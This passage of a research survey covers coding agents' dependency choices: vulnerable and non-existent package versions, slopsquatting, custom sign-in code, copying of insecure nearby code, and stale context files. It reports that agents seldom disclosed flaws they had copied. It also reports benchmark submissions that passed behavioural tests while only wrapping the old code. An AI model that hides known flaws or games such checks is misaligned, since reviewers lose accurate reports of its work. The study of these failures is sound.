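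Moving to 41.0.6 would stop the crash but leave CVE-2023-50782, a weakness in the library's RSA decryption that may let an attacker recover protected messages. Version 42.0.0 fixed it. Many libraries put their most disruptive changes in releases that raise the first version number, so these updates need more checking. They are also often unavoidable. Wang and colleagues found no CVE-free release with the same first number for 1,226 of the 1,289 vulnerable library versions in their results.

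The first flaw would not affect a program that only encrypts text, because such a program never opens a PKCS#7 file. But a design that lists "cryptography 41.0.3" doesn't show a reviewer the advisories, and it often lacks the detail needed to tell which parts of the library the program will use.

### Packages and versions that do not exist

In PinTrace, 2,998 of the 26,691 library mentions with versions in comments (11.23%) matched no release on PyPI. In 2,757 of these, the library was real but the version number, though plausible, did not exist. For example, several models gave opencv-python 4.8.0, which leaves off the last part of the real version number. In the other 241, the package name was missing from PyPI, often because the model had used the name that appears in code (`bio`) instead of the name used to install the package (`biopython`).

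If a model names a version that doesn't exist, the installation fails and the developer loses a few minutes. An invented package can be more dangerous, because anyone can register an unused name and publish malicious code under it. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five models about 40,000 Python and JavaScript prompts each in April 2026, and later checked the packages they named against the live registries. Between 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini) of package mentions referred to packages that did not exist when the model named them. Spracklen and colleagues had used the same prompts on models from 2023 and 2024, and found average rates of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones.

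DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model in the newer test, scored 4.80%, so it no longer lagged behind the commercial models. But the best result hardly changed from the earlier study's lowest rate of 3.59%. The models Churilov tested included small and low-cost ones, one of them on its minimal reasoning setting, and none could search the web or check a registry.

All five models invented the same 104 package names. Churilov suggests that the models learned from the same tutorials, some of which use informal package names, and that they extend naming patterns too far. Ember's modules have names that look like separate packages, so models try to install `@ember/service` on its own. More than half of the 104 names differ from a real package's name by one character.

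Few of the invented names have been used in attacks so far. People registered 25 of the 2,282 names within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it. Registering a name is free, so an attacker can register one and wait for a rare mistake.

Invented packages are easy to overcount. In earlier versions of the paper, Churilov counted some correct import names as invented packages and used outdated package lists. Correcting these and some smaller errors lowered every model's measured rate of invented packages by about a fifth.

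### Instructions, version lists and documentation

The obvious remedy is to tell the model to avoid vulnerable versions. Wang and colleagues tried this by repeating the comment prompt with three kinds of help. The first was an instruction to avoid versions with known CVEs. The second was a list giving a suitable version of each library, which the researchers had picked from the vulnerability database. The third added documentation of functions that seemed relevant to the task to that list. Results for five of the ten models show the pattern.

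| Tasks with at least one vulnerable version | No help | Instruction | Version list | List and documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.2% | 44.0% | 10.9% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.5% | 54.8% | 15.0% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.7% | 51.9% | 15.8% | 13.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54.0% | 54.6% | 25.0% | 21.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.7% | 49.9% | 27.6% | 26.6% |

The instruction made no meaningful difference. Exposure fell for six of the ten models, by 2.2 points at most, and rose for the other four. With the version list, exposure dropped to between 10.9% and 27.6%. Some remained because 8.67% of the libraries had a CVE in every release and the models added libraries that were not on the list.

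The researchers scored the answers with the same database they had used to draw up the list, so the improvement mainly shows that models will copy a version when given one. A project rule to "use secure, up-to-date libraries" probably achieves very little, while a rule that gives the exact version is likely to work as long as someone keeps it current.

The list also raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass rate on the BigCodeBench tests from 7.3% to 45.9%, mainly because its libraries now installed. GPT-5.4 had already been choosing versions that installed, and its pass rate fell slightly with the list, from 48.6% to 46.7%.

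Using a function that has changed since training is harder for a model than copying a version number, because the documentation in the prompt may contradict thousands of examples the model has learned from. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this conflict with 270 changes to eight Python libraries, all from releases after December 2023. The maintainers had deprecated or removed a function in 45 cases, altered one in 128, and added one in 97. The researchers asked 11 models with earlier training cutoffs to write a short example using each new or changed function, or the replacement for a deprecated one.

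With only a brief description of the change, the models made some attempt to follow it in 74.64% of the examples, and 42.55% of those attempts ran. Adding the official documentation raised the share of examples with an attempt to 92.87% and the share of attempts that ran to 66.36%. Multiplying the averages suggests that the code followed the change and ran in roughly 32% of all the examples with the description alone, and 62% with the documentation too. Asking the models to reason first and then check their own code brought the share of attempts that ran to about 74%.

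Altered functions were the hardest for models to use. Even with documentation, only 58.19% of attempts to use them ran, perhaps because a function keeps its name when a parameter changes, so models still call it the old way. Models also had trouble with new functions that resembled old ones. For example, GPT-4o mini was given the documentation for `numpy.unique_values`, which was new in NumPy 2.0, but it called the older `numpy.unique` and named a variable `unique_values`.

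These numbers come from models that are weak by 2026 standards. GPT-4o mini was the strongest, and others were small enough to run on a laptop. Even in the best condition, 47.9% of the code that tried to follow the change but didn't run failed for unrelated reasons such as syntax errors. Counting every failure as a case of the model relying on memory over documentation would therefore overstate the conflict between them. Newer models may well follow documentation more faithfully.

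In *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (October 2026), Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues used some stronger models and libraries that change unusually fast. They first examined 100 files that Mistral, DeepSeek and other models had written with frameworks for building AI applications, such as LangChain, and found 228 import errors across 84 of the files.

Only 17 of those errors involved deprecated imports. In 93 cases, the model imported a real component from the wrong place, often because the maintainers had moved it. For example, code imported `ChatOpenAI` from `langchain.chat_models`, although it is now in a separate package, `langchain_openai`. Another 79 imports were missing, 28 referred to things that had never existed, and 11 were unnecessary.

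Majdoub and colleagues then built a system that works out which libraries a task needs, fetches their current documentation, writes the code, compiles it and has another agent look for mistakes. On 300 new tasks, it cut GPT-5's library errors from 168 to 104. Invented libraries fell from 28 to 11 and deprecated ones from 49 to 31, but imports from the wrong place fell only from 35 to 31. The system also cut DeepSeek-V3's errors from 196 to 114. When the researchers removed only the documentation, that count rose to 177, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the documentation. The models were still not reliable with the system, as GPT-5 used a deprecated library about once in every ten tasks.

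### Newer models and agents that can search

Earlier tests gave much worse results. Ashik and colleagues report that models tested in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Chong Wang and others, 2025) used deprecated functions at rates of 25% to 38% when completing code for eight Python libraries. The first version of the GitChameleon benchmark (2024) had 116 problems that each required a particular library version. GPT-4o solved 39.9% of them when it had ten tries at each.

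In *GitChameleon 2.0*, Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025) enlarged the set to 328 problems from 26 libraries and checked every answer by running it. Leading models of the time, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o1, solved 48% to 51% of the problems. Most of the models had probably seen the required versions in training, so the difficulty was telling the versions apart. For example, when asked for a violin plot in seaborn 0.13.0, GPT-4o mini used the deprecated `bw` parameter.

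Misra and colleagues also found that supplying documentation raised GPT-4.1's score from 48.5% to 58.5%. Letting a model see the error from a failed test and try again often helped more, raising GPT-4.1 mini's score from 44.2% to 68.0%.

Web search alone was less useful. An agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 41.7% of the problems when it could search with DuckDuckGo, and 55.3% when it could also run its code. Claude Code, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with internet and terminal access, solved 48.8%, the same as the model without any tools. Agents with a search tool evidently did not always use it well. These agents ran on models from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how often a current agent would succeed.

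More recent models are much more accurate on questions about versions. On questions from Cipollone and colleagues, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 averaged about 86 out of 100 for functions that had changed, without any tools. That score is not comparable with the 48% to 51% on GitChameleon 2.0, which used different questions and required working programs. But the gap between scores for changed and unchanged functions narrowed in later generations of models.

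Models still make such mistakes in ordinary use. Majdoub and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 for a LangChain program that answers questions about a PDF, and three of its imports used old locations for components that had since moved. An agent that ran the program would get an error at once and could look up the new locations.

Moment.js would not cause such an error. Cipollone and colleagues point out that an agent looks up documentation only when it notices a gap in its knowledge, and it has no reason to look when an old function still works. This may be why two models in Datadog's test tried to install a deprecated release of multer.

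Design documents are especially prone to this problem. Running the code was among the most effective aids in Misra and colleagues' tests, but an agent that is still writing a design has no code to run. Unless it looks up each library it names or is given a list, it chooses based on what was common in its training data.

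## What agents choose when the document does not say

A request to "add sign-in" describes what users should be able to do, but not how to build it. A coding agent can't finish the feature without choosing between a hosted sign-in service, a library inside the application, and custom code. If the application stores passwords, the agent must also choose a way to hash them (scramble them so that a thief who copies the database cannot read them), a way to remember who has signed in, and a limit on wrong guesses. The requester may not know that these choices exist.

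Even a detailed request leaves some choices to the agent. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had Claude Code (running on Opus 4.6) and Codex (running on GPT-5.4) build the same web application in six sessions each. The first prompt asked for registration and login by email and password, a local database of users, and a signed token to identify the user on each later request, but it did not specify how to hash the passwords or create the tokens. Claude Code used the bcrypt library for hashing in all six sessions. Codex never used bcrypt and relied on functions built into the programming language instead. In two sessions, Codex also wrote its own token code, although well-tested libraries exist for this purpose.

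A security reviewer could accept either hashing method. The protections the agents left out matter more. None of the 12 applications slowed down an attacker who made 20 failed login attempts in quick succession, and only three rejected the single letter "a" as a password. The prompt did not ask for either protection.

The prompt specified a local database of users, which meant the application would store passwords itself. Many organisations forbid this, and a shorter prompt leaves even that decision to the agent.

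### Five routes to an unreviewed choice

*Architecture Without Architects* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) describes five mechanisms by which agents make architectural choices, such as the framework, database and sign-in method. Almost nobody reviews these choices as architectural decisions. The mechanisms come from a survey of six coding tools, and the examples below apply them to the expenses service.

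| Mechanism | How it settles a choice | Possible effect on the expenses service |
|---|---|---|
| Model selection | Different models structure software differently | A developer switches models, and the new one writes its own password code |
| Task decomposition | The way an agent divides the work sets the boundaries between parts | Separate sub-agents build receipts and approvals, and each adds its own login check |
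| Default configuration | Without explicit rules, the agent follows habits from its training data | No rule names the approved sign-in service, so the agent picks a familiar public one |
| Scaffolding and autonomous generation | A starter template, or an agent that builds a whole project from one prompt, fixes many choices at once | The template already contains a sign-in library |
| Integration protocols | The coding tool determines how the software connects to other services | The tool writes a direct connection to the payroll system into the code |

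In one illustration of the effect of wording, Claude Code built a customer-service chatbot from each of three prompts. A prompt for a chatbot that answers product questions from a list produced 141 lines of code in two files. A prompt that also required answers in a fixed data format produced 472 lines in four files. A prompt for a chatbot with tools to search a knowledge base, look up accounts and pass customers to a human produced 827 lines in six files.

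The three prompts asked for different things, although Konrad and colleagues describe them as the same task in three wordings. A chatbot that looks up accounts needs more code than one that reads from a list, whoever writes it. Additions that the prompts did not mention are better evidence of what agents choose on their own. In the paper's summary of the prompts, none named a web framework, yet all three programs used Express. The program with tools also stored its state in SQLite, a small database, and the one with a fixed format included code to retry failed requests and supply a fallback answer.

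The researchers ran each prompt once, with one coding tool, and call the result an illustration, not experimental proof. It shows that an agent can add a database nobody requested, but not how often this happens. Single runs also cannot separate the effect of wording from chance. *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) reports a larger test of Claude Code, which ran each prompt three times on the same project with the same model. All three runs gave the same main choice in 73% of cases, but in only 60% of sign-in cases.

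In *Conserved amount, negotiable placement*, Sagenschneider (2026) measured how instructions affect an existing application. An agent running on Opus 4.8 made the same 60 changes to two versions of a sample application, ten times under each of five conditions. One version used Spring, a common Java framework, in the conventional way. The other used OfficeFloor, which builds each business rule as a separate function. The instructions ranged from the bare request to the request plus the formula for scoring the code's structure.

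The total complexity of the finished code changed little, but in the Spring version its arrangement changed greatly. About 34% of all changes landed in a single file with the bare request, compared with about 12% with the formula. In the OfficeFloor version, the share was about 11% with the bare request, and no instruction changed it much, although a second agent that reviewed each change raised it to 15%. The effect of a prompt therefore seems to depend on how much the existing project leaves for the agent to decide. Sagenschneider is affiliated with OfficeFloor. The study measured where the agent put code, not which components it chose.

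### How often Claude Code writes its own

The most detailed figures on components come from Amplifying, a company that tests which tools coding agents choose. Its *What Fable Actually Chooses*, published in July 2026, tested Claude Code with Anthropic's Fable 5 model on four new projects: a web application built with the Next.js framework, a Python service, a web page that runs entirely in the browser, and a command-line tool. The prompts covered 20 categories, such as sign-in, databases and email, and never named a product. A typical one was "add caching", which means keeping copies of recent results so the program can return them faster. The company ran every prompt three times and reset the project after each one.

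Of the 810 responses, 761 contained an identifiable main choice. Fable 5 wrote the feature itself in 163 of those 761 (21.4%), which made custom code more common than any single product. It did so in 28 of the 44 sign-in cases (64%). Amplifying compared these results with those of four earlier models on the same prompts.

| Model | Newest training data | Custom code, all categories | Custom code, caching | Custom code, sign-in |
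|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | August 2025 | 11.0% | 0% | 52% |
| Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | 11.8% | 27% | 50% |
| Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 13.7% | 33% | 42% |
| Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 20.5% | 46% | 50% |
| Fable 5 | January 2026 | 21.4% | 57% | 64% |

Newer models write more of their own code overall, most clearly for caching. Amplifying attributes the increase to model generation, because the two models with the same training cutoff gave similar results. But it tested the August 2025 models in February and the others in June, so changes to Claude Code may also have contributed.

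Sign-in shows no such trend. The share was already about half with the oldest model, and the difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is about six answers. Fable's 44 sign-in choices came from just 15 prompts, so 64% is a rough figure.

"Custom code" covers a wide range. In the February tests, it included Python sign-in code that the agent wrote around established hashing and token libraries, so the agent was not necessarily inventing its own cryptography. Nine of Fable 5's 28 home-made systems kept their sign-in data in browser storage. Users can edit that storage, so these systems can serve as placeholders but can't provide protection.

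A Claude model also classified the February responses. Ong and Vikati checked 50 that it had labelled custom and found that about 80% clearly were, while the rest were ambiguous. If the same rate held for Fable 5's sign-in answers, the true share of custom answers would be closer to half.

The models' choices depended heavily on the kind of project. For the Next.js application, the three models tested in February chose the NextAuth library in 91% of cases, while for the Python service they wrote their own sign-in code every time. Fable 5 most often chose a different library, Better Auth, for Next.js. The pooled figure of 64% therefore depends on Amplifying's mix of projects.

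In one answer, Fable 5 said it built its own sign-in because Supabase, a hosted service, "needs an account and API keys only you can create". The same obstacle may arise inside a company, where a team often has to register an application before it can use the official sign-in service. An agent that has to deliver working software in one session has a reason to avoid that step by writing its own password code, which it can do at once.

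Fable 5 often left a note about what should replace its code. For 53 of the 163 custom features, it named a product as a later upgrade, and for every home-made cache that product was Redis, a widely used data store. These notes would help a reviewer find temporary solutions. But an agent that doesn't know about a company's own sign-in service will recommend a public product instead.

Other agents write their own features too. *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (Ong, 2026) compared Codex on GPT-5.3 with Claude Code on Opus 4.6. The two agents' most frequent choice was the same in seven of 12 categories, and in six of those it was custom code. In the other five, the likely result depended on the agent, much as Konrad and colleagues' first mechanism predicts.

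Amplifying has a commercial interest in these findings. It offers services to makers of developer tools in *Improve how agents find, understand, and use your product*, and sells reports to investors. Both groups have more reason to buy if they believe that agents' habits decide which products succeed. The counts may still be right, but the company chose the prompts, projects and categories, which affect the results. Its page for investors, *AI agents are reshaping market share. Who's winning?*, reports a separate test of 240 sign-in decisions in which agents built 82.5% from scratch. In the same test, they chose WorkOS, a commercial service, for 27% of requests for company-wide single sign-on, so a more specific request can evidently lead to a different choice.

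### From new projects to established ones

Amplifying's projects were nearly empty, and Fable 5 cited this as a reason for writing its own code. It built a cache in the program's memory because the project had no Redis or database. The same reasoning would favour Redis in an established application that already used it. Such an application may also have a sign-in system that the agent only needs to connect to the new feature, so the rate of home-made sign-in could be much lower there.

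But agents often overlook what an established project contains. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, with two agent programs on mature Python libraries. Each task was a series of five requests, and a reference solution showed which existing functions could be reused. Even the best combination of model and agent program did not call 24.3% of the library functions that the reference solution used.

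Some of those omissions may have been reasonable, since a good solution can differ from the reference. Duplicating existing functions is harder to excuse. The share of task series containing a rewritten version of an existing function rose from 13.8% after the first request to 50.8% by the fifth, while the share of tests that passed barely changed. Over the same requests, the share of relevant library code that the agents read fell from 83.6% to 35.4%.

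Reviewers may not object to such duplication. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests often ignore existing code, while reviewers respond to them neutrally or positively. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) also cites earlier research by Watanabe and colleagues, which found that when Claude Code's pull requests needed revision, it was often because they did not follow the project's own standards.

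None of these studies measured how often agents bypass an approved service, for example by writing their own sign-in code in an established project. They suggest that existing code is only a partial safeguard. An agent can find a function by searching the project, but it can find the approved sign-in service that way only if the project already uses it.

### Why home-made sign-in can break a rule

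Suppose the company in the expenses example requires every internal application to identify employees through its current sign-in service. An agent that doesn't know this designs a table of email addresses and hashed passwords, using bcrypt and a standard token library. The company allows both libraries, and neither is deprecated or has a known vulnerability, but the design still breaks the rule because it doesn't use the sign-in service.

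The code may work well and still cause the problems that the rule is meant to prevent. When an employee leaves, the company disables their account in the central service, and they lose access to every application that relies on it. The expenses service would keep accepting their old password until someone deleted their account there as well. If the company later required a code from a phone as well as a password, engineers would have to add this to each home-made login system. The security team would also have no central record of who had signed in to the expenses service, or from where.

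A search for disallowed packages would not catch this design because it contains none. Scanners for insecure code and vulnerable packages may miss it too. Ong and Vikati ran several on the applications that Claude Code and Codex built in 12 sessions, and the scanners found nothing. They did not flag one application's hand-written token code, which compared signatures with an ordinary equality test. In theory, an attacker could learn something about the correct signature from how long that test takes. The scanners also had no information about any company's sign-in policy. A reviewer is more likely to notice the problem if the design must list the choices that the requester did not make.

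Writing a feature from scratch is sometimes the better choice. A small in-memory cache suits a program that runs as a single process, and each package a project does not install is one fewer that an attacker can compromise. On 31 March 2026, for instance, an attacker took over the lead maintainer's account for axios, a popular JavaScript library, and published two malicious versions. A company can therefore reasonably encourage custom code for small features but forbid it for sign-in.

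*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark, DepDec-Bench, that makes this distinction. In one example, an agent must fix code that reads dates without adding a dependency. It passes if it uses a suitable library that the project already has, and fails if it adds another or writes its own date parser. In another example, the agent must verify a digital signature. It should use an approved cryptography library, and the benchmark counts home-made cryptography as unsafe.

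Each task would run once with the rules in the prompt and once without them. Comparing the two runs would show whether an agent breaks a rule because it cannot follow it or because the rule was not in the prompt. The Purdue University researchers have not yet reported any agent's score.

### Libraries in real pull requests

To find out whether agents' choices of dependency have practical consequences, Singla and colleagues examined 33,596 pull requests written by agents and 6,618 written by people in 2,807 popular GitHub repositories. For each package that a pull request added or updated, they checked whether the chosen version had a vulnerability that was already public when the pull request was submitted.

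Agents chose a vulnerable version in 924 of 37,574 additions and updates (2.46%), and people did so in 659 of 40,110 (1.64%). These rates are far below those in PinTrace, which included only libraries with a recorded CVE and counted tasks rather than individual packages. A patched version already existed for 86.58% of the agents' vulnerable choices and 83.31% of the people's, so both groups could have avoided most of these choices.

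The agents' choices would be harder to correct. Moving to a patched release required a major upgrade, the kind most likely to break existing code, in 36.8% of the agents' cases and 12.9% of the people's. This would fit models' tendency to name old versions, which are often further from the patched release.

The researchers also compared changes that introduced a known vulnerability with changes that removed one. Agents introduced 98 more than they removed, while people removed 1,316 more than they introduced. The researchers did not match the tasks, so this does not show that people would have done better at the agents' work. A developer whose job is to clear security alerts will remove many vulnerabilities, while an agent adding a feature may have no reason to touch old packages. The two groups were probably doing different work, since people made almost ten dependency changes per pull request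 on average and agents made fewer than two.

The agents in this data are also old. According to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), their pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025. Codex wrote 21,799 of them and Claude Code only 459, so the results are weak evidence about the Claude models that Amplifying tested.

*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) examined 26,760 agent pull requests from the same collection, in four groups of languages, and reached a more reassuring result. The agent's code imported a library in 29.5% of the pull requests, but only 345 (1.3%) added a new dependency to the project. Most of the imported libraries evidently came with the language or were already in the project. When agents added a dependency, they specified a version 75% of the time.

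The two studies can both be right because their percentages measure different things. The 1.3% is the share of pull requests in which an agent adds any library. The 2.46% is the share of added or updated packages for which the agent chose a version with known vulnerabilities.

Additions also come in clusters. The 345 pull requests added 2,128 dependencies, about six each, and a few that created entire projects added many at once. A low average across all pull requests is therefore a poor guide to a design for a new service, where the agent may choose most of the components in one session.

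The counts of additions are harder to reconcile. Singla and colleagues found about 24,000 additions by agents, more than eleven times as many as Twist and Zhang. Singla and colleagues covered more languages and all of the agents' pull requests, while Twist and Zhang excluded lock files, which record every package a project installs, including those that other packages bring in. These differences may not explain the whole gap. Twist and Zhang found new dependencies in only 9 of 7,480 TypeScript and JavaScript pull requests, which seems low for languages whose projects rely on many small packages. Their method searches fragments of changed files for known patterns, and they acknowledge that it can miss cases. The true share of pull requests that add a library may therefore be higher than 1.3%.

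Both studies counted dependencies from the files that list packages, so neither could detect an agent writing its own replacement for an approved service. An agent that wrote its own password system with built-in functions, for example, would add no dependency. It would therefore look as cautious in Twist and Zhang's data as the agents whose additions they interpret as conservative and security-conscious.

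## How an organisation's retired systems and restricted APIs get into a design

A model's training data may cover Moment.js, but it almost certainly doesn't cover a particular company's sign-in service or salary API. If either one appears in a design, the agent probably found it while working. Its search for existing services can turn up ones the company wants to abandon. In the expenses example, the agent could come across both components in four places.

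| Where the agent looks | Retired sign-in service | Salary API |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring code | An older travel-booking application signs employees in through it | The payroll team's own program calls it |
| Wiki page or old spec | A page on adding sign-in still gives its address | A list of internal APIs describes it but omits the restriction |
| Tests | A test logs in to it with an invented account | A test contains a sample reply with a pay-grade field |
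| The running service | It responds to requests | It accepts calls from any program on the internal network |

All of these sources help the agent write working code. None of them shows whether the company allows the component in a new application.

### Why agents copy the code around them

Copying the surrounding code is usually right. An application is easier to maintain if all its parts report errors in the same format, and other programs may rely on that format. Existing code also reflects constraints that nobody wrote down, and an agent working alone has few other ways to learn about them.

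*Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly agents copy existing code. The researchers built a small web service with six endpoints (addresses that each accept one kind of request) and asked four agents, running on two Claude and two GPT models, to add another. Each task left open a detail with two possible options, such as returning an identifier as a number or as text. The agents chose the same option in 359 of 360 runs when there were no existing endpoints to copy. When all six endpoints used the other option, the agents followed them in 359 of 360 runs.

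The prompt in that second test told the agents to follow the project's conventions, so the result partly measures how well they follow instructions. But the researchers also ran tests in four open-source projects without telling the agents which approach to use. The agents handled errors the same way as nearby code in all 945 working solutions that the researchers could classify. When deciding whether to wrap a reply in an outer field, they followed nearby code in 355 of 417 working solutions.

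Nearby code influenced the agents far more than code elsewhere in the project. When adding an endpoint for tasks, they adopted an unusual pattern in 347 of 360 runs if only the three existing task endpoints used it, but in 13 of 360 if only the three project endpoints did. These were small choices of style, and agents may choose services differently. If they choose services the same way, an exemplary application elsewhere in the company's code would do little to stop an agent from copying the sign-in code of the application it is extending.

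Agents also copy faults from existing code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) removed part of a function from real C and C++ projects and had five agents rewrite it. Each of the 20 tasks came in two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. The share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower, on average, when the similar code was insecure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%.

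The effect was much smaller when agents built a new web application alongside others that they did not need to read. When those other applications were insecure, the share of correct and secure solutions was 3.4 percentage points lower than when there were no other applications. Copying therefore seems to matter most when the agent has to work with older code, for example to add a feature to an existing application.

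The agents could often recognise the flaws they had copied. Sun and colleagues asked three agents to review their own insecure C and C++ code, and the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. When asked why they had written the code that way, the agents cited similar code in the project in 76.5% of their explanations. These explanations may not reveal the real cause, but they are consistent with the controlled comparison. The agents seldom warned of the flaw in their final messages, and three of the five never did.

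A code review would be even less likely to expose the retired sign-in service. Anyone who knows what to look for can spot a missing security check, but the call to the old service looks exactly as it did when the company approved it.

### Why copying goes wrong during a migration

When a company replaces a service, most of its code still uses the old one until the migration is well advanced. An agent that copies what it sees will therefore keep writing code that depends on the old service. Each addition gives later agents another example to copy and engineers another application to move.

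The experiments by Zhu and colleagues suggest that this could continue until late in a migration. Agents adopted a pattern in 21% of runs when one of the three nearby files used it, 49% when two did, and 96% when all three did. Which files use the pattern also matters. In one test, GPT-6 Sol went from adopting the pattern in none of 15 runs to adopting it in all 15 when the researchers moved the same two examples to different files.

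Asking agents to be wary of existing code is a poor remedy. In the web application tests, Sun and colleagues compared a warning not to bring in bugs from existing code with an instruction to follow its style. The warning reduced both the harm from nearby insecure code and the benefit from nearby secure code. During a migration, a similar warning might make an agent less likely to copy both the old sign-in code and code that already uses the new service.

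Agents may also leave the old system in place even when their task is to migrate away from it. *SWE Refactor Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can move a whole project to a different set of technologies. Some submissions kept the old C code in a file with a new suffix, and others wrapped the old implementation in a thin new layer. Both kinds passed every behavioural test. In total, 30 submissions passed all the behavioural tests but failed a separate check of whether the agent had done the migration.

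The same thing could happen with the sign-in service. An agent might write a module called `new_sign_in` that passes each request to the old service. The module would work until the company switched the old service off. In the meantime, other agents could find the module and treat it as the approved replacement.

### Old internal pages and the Amazon incident

Documents that haven't been updated to match the code can mislead an agent. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a case in which a specification for a combat system still named data fields that the project had replaced. The agent followed it and routed damage calculations through a deprecated path. The code looked correct, and only testing during the same session revealed the mistake.

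A more prominent case occurred at Amazon in March 2026, during a series of outages on its shopping website and app. Amazon said publicly that an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". It said that this was the only one of the incidents that involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code.

According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times reported that Amazon had described a "trend of incidents" over several months, with "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, also for Fortune, adds that Amazon had four serious incidents in one week. One of them kept shoppers from checking out or seeing their account information for six hours. The Financial Times had seen two versions of a document for a meeting about the outages, and the later one left out the reference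 to AI-assisted changes.

Roytburg also cites internal documents obtained by CNBC. In them, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for Amazon's e-commerce infrastructure, acknowledged that the company had not fully established safeguards for generative AI. He planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shopping site. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing this requirement and says the Financial Times corrected some of its initial claims.

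The dispute is about how much AI contributed to the outages overall. The company acknowledges the advice from the old wiki but says the cause of that incident was "unrelated to AI". It blames systems that let an engineer's error affect more than it should have. The published accounts do not identify the wiki page, the advice or the outage that followed, so there is no basis for linking the wiki to the six-hour failure. They also don't mention a design document or a retired service.

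The incident shows that an outdated page can affect a live system through an AI tool and a person who trusts it, but not how often this happens. A design document could make such an error harder to notice. A person who opens a wiki page can see that it was last edited in 2021, but an agent may copy the sign-in address into a new design without the date.

### Context files that no longer match the code

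Agents receive some documents without searching for them. One example is a context file, such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which is a text file of project instructions that an agent loads at the start of each session. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects where the context file required one convention and all the existing code used another. In this experiment, 90.1% of agents' choices followed the outdated file.

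Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still followed the outdated file in most of its choices. Codex CLI mentioned it in only two of 80. Codex CLI also changed existing code to follow the outdated file in 20 runs, and 17 of those rewrites made the original tests fail.

Xu and Wu attribute this to how agents receive information. The agent software presents a context file to the model as instructions, while existing code arrives as output from a file-reading tool. Developers train models to give instructions more weight than tool output, partly so that text hidden in a web page cannot take control of an agent. This would also explain why agents copy nearby code when they have no instruction on the matter. A wiki page that an agent opens with a tool would probably carry less weight than a context file, although the experiment did not test this.

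The researchers also tested adding a sentence to the user's instruction file, as a remedy, that gives existing code precedence over documentation. It raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. This works when the code is more current than the document. During a migration, the document may describe the new sign-in service while most of the code still uses the old one. The added sentence would direct agents to the old service.

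Two studies have looked for outdated references in real context files. In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) searched context files in 356 public repositories for names that were in the code when someone first committed the file but had since disappeared. They found at least one in 23.0% of the repositories. For example, a context file in a Microsoft project still named tsyringe, a library the project no longer used.

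That percentage makes the problem look larger than it is. Only 230 of 18,048 references (1.27%) had apparently gone out of date, and one of the researchers inspected 50 of those and found that 32 really were outdated. However, the method could not detect outdated references added in later edits.

Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 41,090 file and folder paths in context files from 3,346 open-source projects. They could not find 5.3% of the paths, but many of those were examples or had other innocent explanations, and they estimate that 2.2% were real errors. They also tracked paths that were correct when written. Over a median of 1.7 months, 2.6% of these went out of date, and developers or agents corrected or removed 61% of the outdated paths, usually in the same commit that changed the code.

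Context files are therefore mostly accurate about where things are. But both studies checked for references to things that no longer exist. The retired sign-in service still exists, so a context file that gave its correct address would pass either check.

### Rules that existing code already breaks

Context files also contain rules about which libraries and other parts of a program each part may use. Ghimire and Damian collected 184 such rules from 115 projects, using a language model whose output a researcher reviewed. They then used a program to compare the rules with the import statements in the code.

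The program flagged 51 rules as already broken on the day someone wrote them. Human review confirmed 33 of them, or 18% of all the rules. The true number is probably higher, because the program missed violations of five rules in a sample of 40 that appeared to hold. Nearly all the rules that were broken at the start stayed broken, and only four rules appeared to hold at first and break later.

In 26 of the 33 confirmed cases, all the offending code was older than the project's first context file. The teams had apparently written down how they wanted new code to look rather than describing the existing code. Several of the rules described a migration. One project forbade MUI, a library of interface components, which it said it was removing. The code had 132 imports that broke this rule when the rule was written and 74 at the end of the study. Another project forbade new dependencies on a legacy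 package, `pkg/og/`, and the number of offending imports stayed at 21.

An agent in such a project reads a rule against MUI and then sees dozens of files that use it. When existing code breaks a rule in a context file, the file usually doesn't explain that the old code is an exception. Ghimire and Damian recommend stating the goal, the current exceptions and the direction of change, so the agent has a reason not to copy the older files.

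They also examined 7,480 later commits that changed code covered by a rule. Only 14 commits added a confirmed violation.

| | Commits | Commits that broke a rule | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
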